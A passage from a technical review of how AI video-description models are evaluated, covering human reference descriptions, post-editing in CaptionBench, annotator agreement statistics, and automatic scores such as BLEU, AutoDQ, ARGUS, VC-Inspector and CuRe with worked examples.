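| Which model should write descriptions? | Free description | Score inventions and omissions separately |
| Do descriptions contain the details that a search index or video generator needs? | Fixed questions put to the finished description | Include questions about things that are absent |
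| Can the model detect one specific fact? | Paired yes/no questions | Repeat them with a blank video |
| Can the model choose the best of several drafts? | Ranking | Agree first on which errors are worse |
| Can the model find errors in descriptions? | True/false labels for each sentence | Compare it with a rule that flags everything |
| Does the model use the order of events? | Questions about order | Repeat them with the frames reversed |

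Questions are still useful after a free-description test for finding out why a model left something out. If a description of the kitchen clip omits the kettle boiling over, an evaluator can ask the model whether the kettle boiled over. A correct answer suggests that the model had the information but didn't report it, as long as the model doesn't give the same answer when shown a blank video.

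## Establishing what the video shows: human references and human correction

To score a free-form description, an evaluator needs a record of what the video shows. People can produce this record by watching the video and writing a reference description from scratch, or by correcting a model's text until it is acceptable, which is known as post-editing. An evaluator can reuse a reference description for any later model, whereas a correction applies to only one model's text but shows exactly what was wrong with it.

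### Instructions for the people who write references

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* gave untrained crowdworkers little more than the instruction "Describe this video in detail", which leaves much unspecified, and got about 110 words per clip. Many of the workers lacked the vocabulary to describe what they saw. For example, one described an ordinary building as a "circular tower" because a fisheye lens had bent its straight lines.

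A guideline is useful where two careful people would otherwise write different things. Left and right are a common case. If a man facing the camera steps to his left, he moves towards the right of the frame, so "he moves left" could mean either direction. Untrained writers also often confuse a camera moving closer to a subject with a lens zooming in, which looks similar. The project's guidelines tell annotators to ignore the sound, to put events in order, and to mark any speculation with phrases such as "it could be that". If several people are in view, annotators must identify each one by clothing, position or action.

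Even this guideline requires annotators to write nothing about people, movement, setting or framing if the clip contains a cut. This works for single shots, but anyone describing an edited film would have to add their own rules.

Instructions reduce the differences between writers but don't remove them. In *TRECVID 2019* (2020), the report on a yearly evaluation campaign for video systems, five people described each video in one sentence. The organisers asked them to cover four things where possible, including the place and the time of day or season. Average sentence length still ranged from 12.83 words for one annotator to 22.07 for another. A model's recall would depend quite heavily on which of these two annotators wrote the reference.

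### Errors in published references

References also contain mistakes. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (April 2026) audited eight widely used datasets. The researchers and their best annotators rated more than 20 random descriptions from each dataset on a scale from 1 (rewrite completely) to 5 (no changes needed).

One of the eight was DREAM-1K, a test set of 1,000 film clips with descriptions written by people. The auditors found occasional invented details and ambiguous references, such as "the object" for a person. Some descriptions used "to her right" to mean the right of the frame, and one described multicoloured hair as green. The descriptions often omitted camera motion even when it was obvious.

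The table shows the ratings for three of the datasets and for the crowdworkers' descriptions.

| Descriptions | Written by | Actions | Positions | Camera | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM-1K | People | 4.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| PE-Video | A model, then corrected by people | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| TUNA-Bench | Trained annotators | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| New crowdsourced set | Untrained workers | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

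DREAM-1K records people's actions well but camera work poorly, so its reference will often contain nothing to support a model's correct claim that the camera pans left. Even TUNA-Bench, which had the best overall rating of the eight, scored low on camera work, partly because its annotators confused cuts with zooms.

The ratings deserve some caution. The auditors rated only twenty-odd samples per dataset, and they warn against comparing scores across datasets because the videos and the level of detail differ. They were also rating alternatives to their own dataset, which they gave 5.0 in every column. The specific errors are more convincing than the ratings because the paper shows examples for each dataset.

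### True details that look like inventions

Even a reference with no mistakes is incomplete. *Omni-Captioner* (2025), a paper on detailed descriptions of video and sound, separates two kinds of hallucination. In one, the model describes something real but gets a detail wrong, such as the colour of a coat, and a reference that mentions the coat will reveal the error. In the other, the model describes something unrelated to the video. This kind is hard to measure reliably because a claim with no match in the reference may be invented, or it may be a true detail that the reference's writer left out.

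The problem is worst for models that write a lot. Suppose model A makes 20 claims about a clip and 18 are true, but the reference contains only 13 of those 18. Its real precision is 90%, but its measured precision is 65%. Model B makes 10 claims, of which 8 are true, and the reference contains 7 of those 8. Its real precision is only 80%, but its measured precision is 70%, so it ranks above model A.

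One way to improve a human reference is to combine descriptions from several people. In *FIOVA*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) had five annotators independently describe each of 3,002 videos, which averaged 33.6 seconds, and a GPT model merged the five descriptions into one. To test the result, ten computer vision experts ranked the merged description and the five originals from 1 (best) to 6 (worst) for 20 of the videos. The merged description had an average rank of 2.20, while the average ranks of the originals ranged from 2.95 to 4.19.

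This is evidence that five people together notice more than one person does, but it is weaker than it looks. When the experts ranked the texts without seeing the videos, the merged text did about as well, at 2.06, so they may mostly have been rewarding its clear structure. Merging also cannot settle disagreements about facts. If three people write that a woman's coat is green and two write that it is blue, somebody has to look at the video again.

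Another remedy is to score only a fixed list of details and ignore the rest of the description. *Describe Anything* (2025) does this for objects in photographs. AI models drafted lists of properties for each object, and people corrected the lists and added important properties that the models had missed. This method avoids penalizing a model for true details outside the list, but it also misses invented details that nobody thought to list.

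Kim and colleagues criticised human-written references as too sparse for long videos and did not use them. Their annotators compared each sentence of a model's description directly with the video, so a true detail counted as true even if nobody had written it down. The drawback is that this procedure does not produce a list of details the description left out.

### Correcting six models' drafts

Post-editing can record both false statements and omissions, because the person correcting a description deletes what is false and adds what is missing. CaptionBench, by Khedia and colleagues, is the most detailed recent example for video. It borrows the method from machine translation, where researchers have long measured quality by how much a person has to change the translation.

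The researchers collected 196 clips with a median length of 10 seconds. All but 15 were shorter than 30 seconds. Of the 196, 107 were stock clips, 35 were first-person clips of household activities, and 54 were internal uploads with no recorded origin. Twelve clips were altered copies of other footage, nine of them played backwards.

Six models described every clip: Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Spark 1.2, Kimi K3, Seed 2.1 Turbo and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrote an overview and a timeline. The median overview length ranged from 64 to 95 words across models. The timelines had about four windows, each with one text on the camera and one on the scene, and a median length of 224 words.

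Twenty-one annotators reviewed the output between 19 and 28 August 2026. An annotator first accepted or rejected the overview. If they rejected it, they corrected the text and tagged its errors with the fixed categories. They then did the same for each window and answered three questions about where the model had placed the window boundaries. Finally, a quality-control reviewer looked at the annotator's work and could change it. The final data include verdicts on 1,144 overviews and 4,672 windows.

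The 392 rejected overviews varied widely in how much correction they needed. About a third needed changes to fewer than six words, and three had no changed words. The researchers therefore also counted failures under stricter thresholds, such as one that ignored corrections of fewer than six words.

Khedia and colleagues argue that a correction is better value than a reference because it costs roughly the same to produce and also identifies the model's mistakes. They collected no data on time or cost, so the claim that the costs are similar is an assumption.

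*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* gives timings for a variation on post-editing. A specialist critiques the model's draft, the model rewrites it, and the specialist repeats this if errors remain. One round was enough in 95% of cases. The process took 15 minutes per video, for clips of about six seconds, and produced about 405 words. Crowdworkers writing from scratch also took about 15 minutes but produced 110 words. The longer descriptions can't be credited to the AI drafts alone, because the specialists had also passed a series of exams, and a new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training.

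### What closer reading changed

CaptionBench annotators recorded every type of error more often in the timelines than in the overviews. The table gives the share of the 1,144 descriptions with at least one error of each type.

| Type of error | In the overview | In any window | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3% | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| Important omission | 11.5% | 17.9% | 1.6 |
| Camera or shot misread as an event | 2.7% | 12.8% | 4.7 |
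| Unsupported inference | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Wrong order or timing | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.8 |

Camera errors stand out. The ratio stayed between 4.5 and 5.5 when the researchers left out the altered clips, used only clips that all six models had completed, or relied on a single reviewer's verdicts at both levels.

Khedia and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the form has a camera field for every window, so the model has to make a claim about the camera each time, whereas an overview can avoid camera errors by leaving the camera out. The second is that someone judging a whole paragraph may let an error pass if the general picture is right. They think the first explains why camera errors rose so much more than the rest, and the second explains the smaller rise in all the other types.

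The first explanation is probably right. The evidence for the second is weaker because the annotators were not reading the same text twice. The models wrote the overview and the timeline separately, and the timeline had roughly three times as many words. If annotators spotted camera errors at the same rate per word in both, the share of affected descriptions would rise from 2.7% for overviews to about 8% for timelines. The observed share for timelines was 12.8%. For factual errors, the same calculation predicts about 55%, but annotators recorded 33.9%. Inattentive reading of overviews may still have played a part, but it isn't needed to explain these figures.

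The researchers suggest adding an explicit question about the camera to the overview form to distinguish between their two explanations. Another useful experiment would give one group of annotators the timeline as a single block of text and another group the same text window by window.

Of the overviews that annotators accepted, 35.1% came with a timeline in which the same annotator rejected at least one window, so checking only the overview gives little assurance about the timeline. Those overviews may still be correct. If an overview of the kitchen clip doesn't mention the camera and the timeline describes a camera pan as a dog walking, only the timeline is wrong. Conversely, 12.5% of rejected overviews had a timeline with no rejected windows.

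Errors also clustered within descriptions. If windows had been rejected independently, about 54 of the 250 descriptions with exactly four windows would have had none rejected, and four would have had all of them rejected. The actual numbers were 107 and 34. One misreading may make a whole timeline wrong, but difficult clips and strict annotators would produce the same pattern. An analysis that treats windows from the same description as independent evidence will therefore understate the uncertainty in its results.

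### Edit size as a substitute for severity

To estimate severity, which the annotators had not recorded, the CaptionBench researchers compared each rejected window with its correction, character by character:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total number of characters in both versions. A score of 1 means nothing changed. A correction scoring below 0.55 counted as a "near-total rewrite", and a description with a near-total rewrite in at least one window counted as "critical".

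A small edit can correct a serious error. Changing "The burner is off" to "The burner is on", for example, gives a similarity of 0.91. If the whole text of a window is "She fills a kettle" and the annotator extends it to "She fills a kettle at the sink and puts it on the stove", the similarity is 0.49. That counts as a near-total rewrite, even though the draft was true and the annotator kept every word of it.

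Khedia and colleagues call their critical rates lower bounds because of the first problem. The kettle example suggests that the rates can also be too high, particularly for models that write short windows that annotators have to fill out. Comparing types of error is also complicated, because if an annotator ticks two types for one window, a large rewrite counts towards both, even if only one of them made it necessary.

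### One annotator and one draft

The biggest gap in CaptionBench is that no two people reviewed the same description independently. The quality-control reviewers saw the first annotator's verdict and correction before deciding, and they changed the overview verdict in only 20 of 1,143 cases. That could mean the annotators were very accurate, or that people tend to approve work that looks finished.

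The available figures suggest that the choice of annotator mattered. After removing random noise, the researchers estimated that rejection rates had a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points between annotators and 7.1 between models. Annotators reviewed different mixes of clips and models, and two people handled 34% of the descriptions. The largest differences between models remained after a statistical adjustment for annotators and clips, but small differences could easily come from which annotators reviewed which descriptions.

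Post-editing also keeps the result close to the draft. The corrected overviews kept a median of 93.5% of the draft's words. Much of this overlap is appropriate, because the instructions were to leave accurate wording alone. But a person who starts from a finished paragraph may also accept details they would never have written themselves, an effect known as anchoring. In the clip of someone cleaning a tiled wall, Gemini's draft described people "seen from the arms down", which refers to the framing. In the correction, the person wipes the wall "with both arms down", so the annotator seems to have kept wording that no longer made sense.

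Critiques don't fully prevent this. In one published example from *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, the final text puts one man "on the far left" and another "to his left". This arrangement is either impossible or depends on whose left the writer meant.

Researchers could measure how strong anchoring is by asking some annotators to describe the same clips without seeing a draft, then counting the important events that only those annotators mention. CaptionBench did not include such a group.

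A smaller problem is that the models received silent video, while the annotators had the original files, 15 of which had audible sound. The annotators' instructions did not tell them to ignore the sound, so a model could have lost points for leaving out something it could not hear.

Annotators also recorded error types only for texts they rejected, so the true rates must be at least as high as the reported ones. Analyzing only the rejected texts can also create false patterns. Factual errors and omissions appeared to exclude each other among rejected windows, with a correlation of −0.52, but the correlation across all windows was −0.01. Every rejected window has at least one reason for its rejection, so a rejected window without a factual error is more likely to have an omission.

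The authors work for Deccan AI, which sells annotation, so they have an interest in their paper's recommendation that evaluators pay closer attention to human corrections. However, they report several failed hypotheses and published the scripts behind their numbers. The models' texts and the corrections are available on request, but 89 of the 196 clips are not, so outsiders can recheck only part of the work against the footage.

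### Measuring agreement

The usual way to find out whether a human verdict is more than one person's opinion is to have two people judge the same item separately. The simplest statistic is the share of items on which they agree. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually also report kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two. Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted similarly and also handles missing labels and ratings on a scale.

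The annotators who labeled sentences for Kim and colleagues agreed 76.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance, so their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, even though the researchers had selected them with a pilot task and checked every batch of 100 descriptions. Some of the remaining disagreement probably arose because long, detailed descriptions are hard to check.

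Agreement is higher for simpler tasks. For *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models*, two people independently noted the main people and objects, key actions and camera movements in a random 15% of the videos, with a kappa of 0.84. Agreement also seems to depend on the content of the videos. Liu and Wan used the same kinds of labels for two collections, and agreement on which words were wrong was 0.688 for cooking videos and 0.564 for videos of general human activities.

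Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each find camera errors in three of 100 overviews, with only one overview in common. They agree on 96 of the 100, but kappa is only 0.31 because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when both reviewers rarely mark an error.

Agreement between two people also depends on whether one has seen the other's verdict. The CaptionBench paper reports a kappa of 0.961 between annotators and quality-control reviewers, which would be extraordinary for independent judgements. But the reviewers had already seen the annotators' verdicts, so the kappa only measures how often they changed them, as Khedia and colleagues point out.

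### A protocol for a small evaluation

The following procedure combines a written reference with post-editing. It should suit a team with a few hundred short clips and a handful of annotators.

1. **Write the guideline and try it out.** Decide whether sound, cast lists and outside knowledge count as evidence, whose left is meant, and which details are essential. Have everyone annotate the same ten clips, discuss the differences, revise the guideline and then leave it alone.
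2. **List the essential events before anyone sees a model's text.** One person watches each clip and writes down what a description must contain, with times. This list is the basis for counting omissions, and it limits anchoring.
3. **Assign the work at random.** Hide the models' names and give each annotator a similar mix of models and clips.
4. **Correct each description claim by claim.** Compare every claim with the video, then check the list for anything missing. Ask about the camera explicitly, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.
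5. **Record errors separately from edits.** For each error, note the type, the words affected, the time in the video and how serious it is for the intended use. Note minor errors in accepted descriptions as well.
6. **Have a second person repeat part of the work without seeing the first person's answers.** A 15% sample is a reasonable start for a large dataset, but 15% of 200 descriptions is only 30. With an observed agreement of 76%, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. With 100 descriptions, it would be about 8.
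7. **Calculate agreement before discussing any disagreements.** Report raw agreement and kappa or alpha for the overall verdict, for each common type of error and for severity. If a category has low agreement, clarify its definition and annotate it again, or don't use it to compare models.
8. **Settle disagreements by watching the video again.** A third person should do this and keep the original labels on file. If a claim turns out to be true but is missing from the list of events, count it as correct, and add it to the list only if it is essential.

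## Scoring a description automatically

A developer who tests ten versions of a model on 1,000 clips has 10,000 descriptions to check, far more than a few annotators can correct by hand. Automatic scores make such tests practical, but none measures accuracy directly, and some of the resulting percentages are easy to misread.

### Counting shared words

The oldest scores compare wording. BLEU measures how many of a description's words and short word sequences (up to four words in BLEU-4) also appear in one or more reference descriptions. CIDEr makes a similar comparison but gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole collection, so "fills a kettle" counts more than "there is a".

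Researchers designed both scores for short texts, and the scores work badly when there are many good ways to describe the same thing. For example, if the reference for part of the kitchen clip is "She puts a kettle on the stove", the false description "She puts a kettle in the fridge" shares its first four words with the reference. The true description "The woman sets the kettle on the hob" matches at most three words in a row, so its score on the basic version of BLEU-4 is zero.

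Khedia and colleagues tested whether these scores could separate the overviews that CaptionBench reviewers accepted from those they rejected. Each clip had up to six approved texts, either accepted overviews or corrected versions of rejected ones. The researchers scored each original overview against the approved texts from the other models.

They reported the results as AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted overview scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. Perfect scoring would give an AUC of 1, and random scoring would give 0.5.

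| Score | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.510 | 0.473–0.546 |
| BLEU-4, with only corrected texts as references | 0.479 | 0.431–0.529 |
| Simplified version of CIDEr | 0.528 | 0.488–0.567 |
| Length alone, treating shorter as better | 0.524 | 0.486–0.562 |

All four are about as good as guessing. The average BLEU-4 score was 0.358 for accepted overviews and 0.355 for rejected ones.

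The references in this test were model texts, some of them edited. BLEU might do better with descriptions that people wrote from scratch, but probably not by much, because many of the rejected overviews needed only small corrections. One wrong colour in an 85-word paragraph hardly affects the share of matching word sequences.

BLEU also ranked the models in the wrong order. Qwen3.8-27B came third of six on average BLEU-4, but reviewers accepted the smallest share of its overviews. Its score had benefited from references written by a closely related model, Qwen3.8-Max. When the researchers used only references from other developers' models, it fell to fourth, which was still too high.

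Word overlap is somewhat more informative for short captions of very uneven quality. In *VC-Inspector*, Roy Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025) compared several scores with human ratings on VATEX-Eval, a collection with six captions per video. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. With one reference per video, BLEU-4 reached 0.12 and CIDEr reached 0.18. With nine references, they reached 0.23 and 0.28. The agreement is weak even with nine references, which few evaluators can collect for every clip.

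### Comparing the text with frames

CLIPScore and EMScore can score a description without a reference. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to turn the frames and the description into lists of numbers, and then measure how similar the lists are. On VATEX-Eval, their correlations with human ratings were 0.22 and 0.23 without references, about the same as BLEU-4 with nine references.

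These scores are poor at detecting events described in the wrong order. If a description wrongly says that the woman reads the message before she fills the kettle, the video still contains frames that match the woman, the phone and the kettle. Shuffling the frames would not change a score that averages over them. For the same reason, Khedia and colleagues expect such scores to miss descriptions that report a camera movement as a movement of the subject, although they did not test this.

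The length of descriptions is another problem. Roy Dipta and colleagues also tried ViCLIP, a related model trained on video, and found a higher correlation of 0.31. But ViCLIP accepts only 32 text tokens at a time, far too few for a typical CaptionBench overview.

### AutoDQ: comparing events

A more direct approach is to compare what two texts claim instead of how they are worded. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Tarsier*, introduced a method of this kind called AutoDQ, short for "automatic description quality". It has four steps:

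1. A language model extracts a list of events from the reference and another from the description.
2. A text judge checks whether the reference entails each event in the description. The share that it entails is the precision.
3. The judge then checks whether the description entails each event in the reference. That share is the recall.
4. The evaluator combines the results for all videos and calculates F1 from the overall precision and recall.

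The earlier description of the kitchen clip contains four events: the woman enters, fills a kettle, puts it on the stove and pours a cup of tea. The reference entails three of them, so precision is 75%. If the extractor leaves out the coat, the sleeping dog and the burner, it finds seven events in the reference. The description covers three of those, so recall is 43%. Counting all ten claims gave 80% precision and 40% recall, so the result depends partly on what the extractor treats as an event.

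AutoDQ also checks events one at a time, so a description with all the right events in the wrong order can still get a perfect score, unless the extractor includes the timing in the wording of an event.

Wang and colleagues built the test set DREAM-1K to go with this method. It has 200 clips from each of five sources: live-action films, animated films, stock footage, YouTube and short social media videos. The clips average 8.9 seconds, and their human-written reference descriptions average 59.3 words and 6.3 events. Every clip contains at least one event that a viewer could not identify from a single frame.

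### DREAM-1K scores from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 results, GPT-4o had an F1 of 39.2%, and the weakest open model, Video-LLaVA, had 20.4%. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) also reports scores on the same test. The newest scores are in *Reviso* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, November 2026), a paper about a model that previews a video and then goes back to inspect selected parts.

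| Model | Reported by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 40.8% | 29.7% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 43.4% | 35.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gao and colleagues, July 2026 | 42.7% | 39.3% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | 34.8% | 50.2% | 41.1% |
| Reviso | Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | 42.3% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
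| GPT-6 Astra | Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | 24.7% | 61.8% | 35.2% |

GPT-6 Astra has a lower F1 than GPT-4o had two years earlier, but it probably doesn't describe video worse. It covered 61.8% of the reference events, far more than any other model in the table. Its F1 is low only because its precision is low.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen, assuming that each matched event in one text corresponds to a single event in the other. With 6.3 events per reference, a recall of 61.8% means about 3.9 matched events per clip. If those make up 24.7% of the events in GPT-6 Astra's description, the description has about 16 events, compared with about five for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to have described about three times as many events for each nine-second clip. Some of the additional events are probably wrong, but others may be true details that the reference's writer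 left out.

A model's score also depends on how it works before writing. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model could plan what to look at and use tools before it wrote, and its F1 rose above Reviso's 39.5%.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because AutoDQ's results depend on the language model that runs it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract and judge events. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), a paper on very short serial dramas, kept their prompts but used Qwen3-32B for both steps. Yuan, Wang and colleagues reported an F1 of 42.0% for Tarsier2-7B when they introduced it in *Tarsier2* (2025), but Liu and colleagues measured only 39.2%. That 2.8-point difference is larger than the one between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

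Some developers also train models using measures like the one used in the test. Yuan and colleagues used AutoDQ to choose training examples for Tarsier2. Reviso's training rewarded it for a high F1 between the facts in its descriptions and those in a reference. Both models may have learned which events a reference writer tends to mention, as well as how to describe events correctly. Learning what to mention is useful if the references reflect what readers need, but it does not necessarily mean that a model makes fewer mistakes.

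The highest F1 in these papers has stayed close to 40% since 2024, even though the models have changed greatly. Incomplete references probably explain much of this plateau, and an audit also found errors in some references. Scoring a second human-written description of each clip would show how high a score is realistic. An F1 of 40% doesn't mean that a model is wrong 60% of the time.

### How ARGUS adds the order of events

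ARGUS, by Rawal and colleagues, checks whole sentences instead of extracted events and takes their order into account. The dataset has 500 videos averaging 26.3 seconds, with about 19 sentences to check per video. About 63% of the videos come from free stock sites, 25% from a collection of YouTube clips and 12% from first-person recordings. The reference descriptions are long, averaging 477 words. All but 40 of the videos came from existing datasets that already had descriptions. In the main one, VDC, people had corrected drafts by GPT-4o.

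To measure hallucination, a text judge reads both texts and records three things about each sentence in the model's description:

- **Type:** the sentence is a summary, a visual description or a dynamic action.
- **Verdict:** the reference entails it, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.
- **Evidence:** the line of the reference that supports it, if there is one.

The next step is to match each sentence $i$ of the description to a line $j$ of the reference. Every possible match has a base cost $C_{ij}$, and together these costs form a matrix. The rules are:

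- A sentence that the reference does not entail costs 1, whichever line it goes with.
- An entailed summary or visual description costs 0, whichever line it goes with.
- An entailed action costs 0 on the line that the judge gave as evidence and 1 on any other line.

Actions can also be penalized for being out of order. For each true action, the method counts how many earlier true actions in the description match a later line of the reference than it does. Each such pair adds 0.1 to the penalty. Summaries and visual descriptions have no order penalty, because it rarely matters whether a description mentions a coat before or after a dog.

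ARGUS then looks for the cheapest overall matching with dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by building up from smaller ones. $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ sentences if sentence $i$ goes with line $j$:

$$D(i,j) = C_{ij} + \min_k \left[ D(i-1,k) + P(k,j) \right]$$

Here $k$ is the line matched to the previous sentence, and $P(k,j)$ is the order penalty for matching sentence $i$ to line $j$, given all earlier matches. The calculation starts from zero and adds one sentence at a time. The lowest value after the last sentence is the total cost.

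In most descriptions, each true action has only one free match, so the program has little to decide. The search matters when the judge has linked an invented action to a similar line far away in the reference, which would put many correct actions out of order. The program can then treat the invented action as a content error, with a penalty of 1. Since each out-of-order pair adds a penalty of 0.1, this lowers the total penalty only if it avoids more than ten order violations.

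Longer descriptions have more opportunities for error, so ARGUS divides the total by the highest cost it considers possible:

$$\text{hallucination cost} = 100 \times \frac{\min_j D(n,j)}{(n-d) + 0.1 \times \frac{d(d-1)}{2}}$$

The description has $n$ sentences, of which $d$ describe actions that the reference entails. The first part of the denominator is the penalty if the remaining $n - d$ sentences were all wrong. The second part is the order penalty if the $d$ entailed actions were in reverse order.

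### A worked example

Suppose a model writes five sentences about the kitchen clip, and the ten claims listed earlier serve as the reference.

| Sentence | Type | Verdict | Reference line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog sleeps under the table. | Visual description | Entailed | 5 | 0 |
| The woman wears a red coat. | Visual description | Contradicted | None | 1 |
| She puts a kettle on the stove. | Action | Entailed | 4 | 0 |
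| She fills the kettle. | Action | Entailed | 3 | 0.1 |
| She runs out of the room. | Action | Entailed | 8 | 0 |

The coat is green, so that sentence costs 1. The woman fills the kettle before she puts it on the stove, so the swapped pair adds 0.1. The total is 1.1. With five sentences and three true actions, the maximum is:

$$(5-3) + 0.1 \times \frac{3 \times 2}{2} = 2.3$$

The hallucination cost is 1.1 divided by 2.3, or 48%, although only one sentence in five is false.

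The swapped pair explains little of the difference. With the kettle sentences in the right order, the penalty would still be 43%. The main reason is that a true visual description adds a full point to the denominator, while a true action adds very little, so the same mistake lowers the score much more when the other sentences are actions. For example, suppose one of five sentences is a false visual description and the other four are true and in order. If those four are all visual descriptions, the maximum is 5 and the penalty is 20%. If they are all actions, the maximum is 1.6 and the penalty is 62.5%.

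In an extreme case, a description that lists five true actions in exactly reverse order gets a 100% penalty, the same as one that lists five invented actions.

An ARGUS score is therefore not the share of false sentences, although the paper itself describes its best model, which had a cost of 41%, as producing "up to 40% hallucinated content". Counting the verdicts directly would give that share. Reporting order errors separately would also help, because they make up only about 1% to 4% of the total cost in Rawal and colleagues' results and so barely affect the combined score.

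To measure omission, ARGUS reverses the roles of the two texts and uses the same formula. The description that ends with the cup of tea covers four of the ten reference claims, three of which are actions, and misses six. The maximum is 7.3, so the omission cost is 6 divided by 7.3, or 82%, although only 60% of the claims are missing.

### When a true detail counts as a hallucination

"Contradicted" and "undetermined" verdicts both have a base cost of 1. Suppose the model had mentioned the wall clock instead of the coat. The clock is in the video but not in the reference, so the correct verdict would be "undetermined". The hallucination cost would still be 48%, even though every sentence in the description would be true.

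Rawal and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their example, the judge may mark a flower in the background as a hallucination because the person who wrote the reference did not mention it. They argue that a strict test suits high-stakes uses, because a sentence that passes is very likely to be true. That argument is reasonable for deciding whether to trust an individual sentence, but less convincing for comparing models that give different amounts of detail.

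About two-thirds of the hallucination errors in ARGUS were undetermined, and one-third were contradictions. The undetermined category combines invented details with true ones, and its share was larger for better models, so their scores depend on it more. Reporting the two verdicts separately, as Rawal and colleagues do in a supplementary analysis, at least shows how much of the score comes from clear contradictions.

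Newer tests use the same rule. *OmniCapBench* (2026), which covers descriptions of picture and sound, instructs its judge to count a contradicted fact as "not covered", just like a fact that the reference doesn't mention. The result goes into a precision score from 1 to 5.

### Scoring without a reference

Checking a description against the video itself can avoid the problem of incomplete references. Roy Dipta and colleagues trained a small judge model, VC-Inspector, to do this. It takes 32 frames and a description, and produces a score from 1 to 5 with a short explanation of which objects and actions are wrong.

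Training it required descriptions with known errors. The researchers started with human descriptions from the ActivityNet collection and had a language model replace some of the objects and actions with plausible alternatives, such as "truck" for "car". Before conversion to the five-point scale, the target score was:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{objects and actions changed}}{\text{all objects and actions}}$$

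If a description has two objects and two actions and one of the four is wrong, it scores 0.75, which becomes 4 out of 5. The researchers produced about 374,000 altered descriptions and trained VC-Inspector on a balanced sample of 44,000. They based it on the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL.

The table shows the correlations with human ratings on VATEX-Eval. None of these scores used a reference.

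| Score | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.22 |
| EMScore | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B without the training | 0.35 |
| G-VEval, which uses GPT-4o | 0.39 |
| VC-Inspector 7B | 0.43 |

If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.43 means that VC-Inspector and the human raters put about 71% of pairs in the same order. References still helped G-VEval, which reached 0.45 with one reference and 0.48 with nine. Learning to explain errors seems to have helped VC-Inspector, whose smaller version reached 0.38 with explanations in its training data and 0.34 without them.

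VC-Inspector did even better on planted errors. When one of two descriptions had a single wrong object, the smaller version picked the correct one 99.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for EMScore. But it was trained on very similar errors, so this result is weak evidence of how well it detects the mistakes that real models make.

The training method also limits what VC-Inspector can measure. It never changed attributes, positions or the fine order of events, and Roy Dipta and colleagues list all three as gaps. Both mistakes in the worked example, the red coat and the swapped kettle sentences, are of these kinds. Omissions are a bigger problem, because the altered descriptions contained replacements but no deletions, and the formula has no penalty for leaving something out. It would give "A woman enters a kitchen" 5 out of 5 for the whole clip, so VC-Inspector is closer to a measure of precision.

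The explanations can also help a model revise its text. With up to ten rounds of feedback from VC-Inspector, the event score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on another description test rose from 58.2 to 58.6, and its score for counting objects in videos rose from 17.4 to 20.7. When the untrained Qwen2.5-VL provided the feedback, the event score fell to 18.8, which suggests that poor automatic feedback can lower a score by far more than VC-Inspector's feedback raised it.

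### Checking each claim against both the video and a reference

In a July 2026 paper, Gao and colleagues combine a video judge with a reference. Their claim-level rubric, CuRe, splits a description into small claims by category and scores each claim separately. They designed it as a reward for training video models, but the same calculation can score a finished description.

A language model first divides the description and the reference into claims. A video judge then checks each claim in the description against the video. Finally, the method pairs the supported claims with reference claims that have the same meaning, using each claim only once. A supported claim with a match gets full credit, a supported claim without a match gets half credit, and an unsupported claim gets none. Within each category, the precision is:

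$$\text{precision} = \frac{M + 0.5\,(S - M)}{C}$$

$C$ is the number of claims in the description, $S$ is the number the video supports, and $M$ is the number of supported claims that match the reference. These counts distinguish the clock from the red coat. The table shows what happens to the worked example when only its second sentence changes. For simplicity, it treats each sentence as one event or claim and ignores the CuRe categories.

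| Second sentence | AutoDQ precision (higher is better) | ARGUS hallucination cost (lower is better) | CuRe precision (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The woman wears a green coat" (true, in the reference) | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| "A clock hangs on the wall" (true, not in the reference) | 80% | 48% | 90% |
| "The woman wears a red coat" (false) | 80% | 48% | 80% |

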